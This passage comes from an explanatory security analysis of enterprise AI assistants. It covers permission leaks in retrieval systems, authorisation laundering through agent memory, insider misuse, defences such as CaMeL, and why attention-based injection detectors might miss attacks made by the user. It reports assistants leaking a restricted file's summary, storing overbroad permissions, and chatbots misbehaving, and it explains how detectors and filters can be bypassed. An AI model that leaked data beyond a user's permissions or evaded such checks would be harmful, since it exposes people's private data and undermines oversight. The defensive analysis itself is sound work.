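Stale permissions affect commercial products too. Microsoft's white paper notes that ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise can copy SharePoint content into their own indexes and apply the permissions from the last synchronisation. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends checking permissions again before retrieved text reaches the model. This closes the gap only if the second check reads permissions from the original system, because rechecking the outdated copy would repeat the error.

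File names and search previews need the same protection as the files. In one of Microsoft's tests, a site-wide restriction blocked the user's access to a file, but Claude Enterprise still told him it had found the file and gave a general summary based on the search metadata.

Text can also escape its permissions when the assistant copies it. Suppose the HR director and the finance director may read the restructuring memo, while the finance director and the travel manager may read the travel budget. The finance director asks for a summary of both, and the assistant saves it. Liu's rule for such a summary is that only people who may read every source may read the result:

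readers(summary) = readers(memo) ∩ readers(budget)

Only the finance director is allowed to see the summary. If the software saves it as an ordinary note without labels, a filter that lets unlabelled text through will show it to everyone. Similarly, a cache that stores answers by the wording of the question will give the finance director's answer to the next person who types the same question.

Some assistants store permissions in their memory. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes a test in which the software kept a stored authorisation only if it cited somebody entitled to grant one, but 149 of 2,772 unauthorised requests (5.4%) still got through. The stored record could name the right person but misstate what they had allowed, for how long, or whether they had since withdrawn it. For example, a manager might let an employee look up one address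 once, and the assistant might store this as general permission to look up addresses. The operator can avoid this by having the staff database check its current rules at every call.

Permission checks cannot stop a person from misusing access he is meant to have. A payroll clerk who is allowed to read every employee's address could gather them all for a debt collector. Only 16 of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues' survey considered attacks by authorised users. In their own experiment, a guard removed any text that matched eight consecutive units of a protected source. This eliminated long word-for-word copying but did not keep the facts secret. An attacker who adapted his questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts in three turns, compared with 3.3% in one.

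*AGL-1* suggests that retrieval should also depend on the purpose of the request. That is hard to enforce because the clerk states the purpose himself. Limiting how many records he can open in a day and having a manager read the logs would be more effective. The company faced the same risk before it had an assistant, though collecting the addresses by hand would have taken longer.

### Defences that trust the user

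Some of the most careful recent defences give little protection against a hostile user because they address indirect injection. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One turns the user's request into a plan, and the other reads untrusted material such as emails. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in an email is therefore unlikely to add a step to the plan.

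CaMeL builds its plan from the user's message and, as Tallam and Miller point out, assumes that message is benign. If the employee in version C asks to change his colleague's bank account, the planning model includes that step in the plan. A policy on who may edit which record would still stop him, but that is the authorisation check from the previous pages, and it works without the rest of CaMeL. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose screening the user's message first. That adds another input filter, with the same false alarms and weakness against new wordings.

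Definitions of prompt injection often assume that the user is not the attacker. Nasr and colleagues define it as an attempt to turn a system against its user's intentions, and call it a jailbreak when the user works against the model's designer. An employee who attacks his employer's travel rule fits neither definition well. A product that stops "prompt injection" in this sense may never have been tested against a hostile user.

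Detectors that look inside the model can also assume that the user is not the attacker. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five of these detectors on planted instructions. Attention Tracker was the best at recognising attacks that had succeeded. Given one successful attack and one harmless prompt, it would score the attack higher 95% of the time on one model and 89% on the other. It measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. When the user is the attacker, a model that obeys the attack is still attending to the user's instruction, so the detector would probably miss it. The study did not test this case, because it placed even direct attacks inside external content for a harmless task, which made every attack indirect.

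### The NCSC's advice and the case for training

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, called language models an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He argued that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a language model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

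David C advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword a message endlessly, and against products that claim to "stop" the attack. He also recommends monitoring failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their method and cause failures as they do.

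He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. In direct injection that person is the employee, so the assistant should make tool calls under the employee's own identity. If the context also contains an email from a stranger, the assistant should have no more privileges than the stranger. The rule therefore covers a hostile user without a separate theory of direct injection, but an assistant that reads outside email could then do very little.

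Training is still useful to an operator who follows his advice, because permissions can't express most of what the operator wants from a travel assistant. No access list would have stopped the DPD bot from swearing or the Chevrolet bot from offering a car for a dollar, because neither needed any data or tool to do it. Training is also one of the few measures that might make the model refuse the payroll clerk, who passes every permission check. When a label is missing, a model that usually refuses gives the operator more time to notice.

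Nasr and colleagues found that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect it against new ones. They write that image-recognition research achieved meaningful robustness only by generating fresh attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's hierarchy training for GPT-5-Mini follows this approach, but paid testers still succeeded on more than a tenth of tasks afterwards. That failure rate may be acceptable for a rule about travel expenses, but it is too high if training is the only protection for a colleague's salary details.
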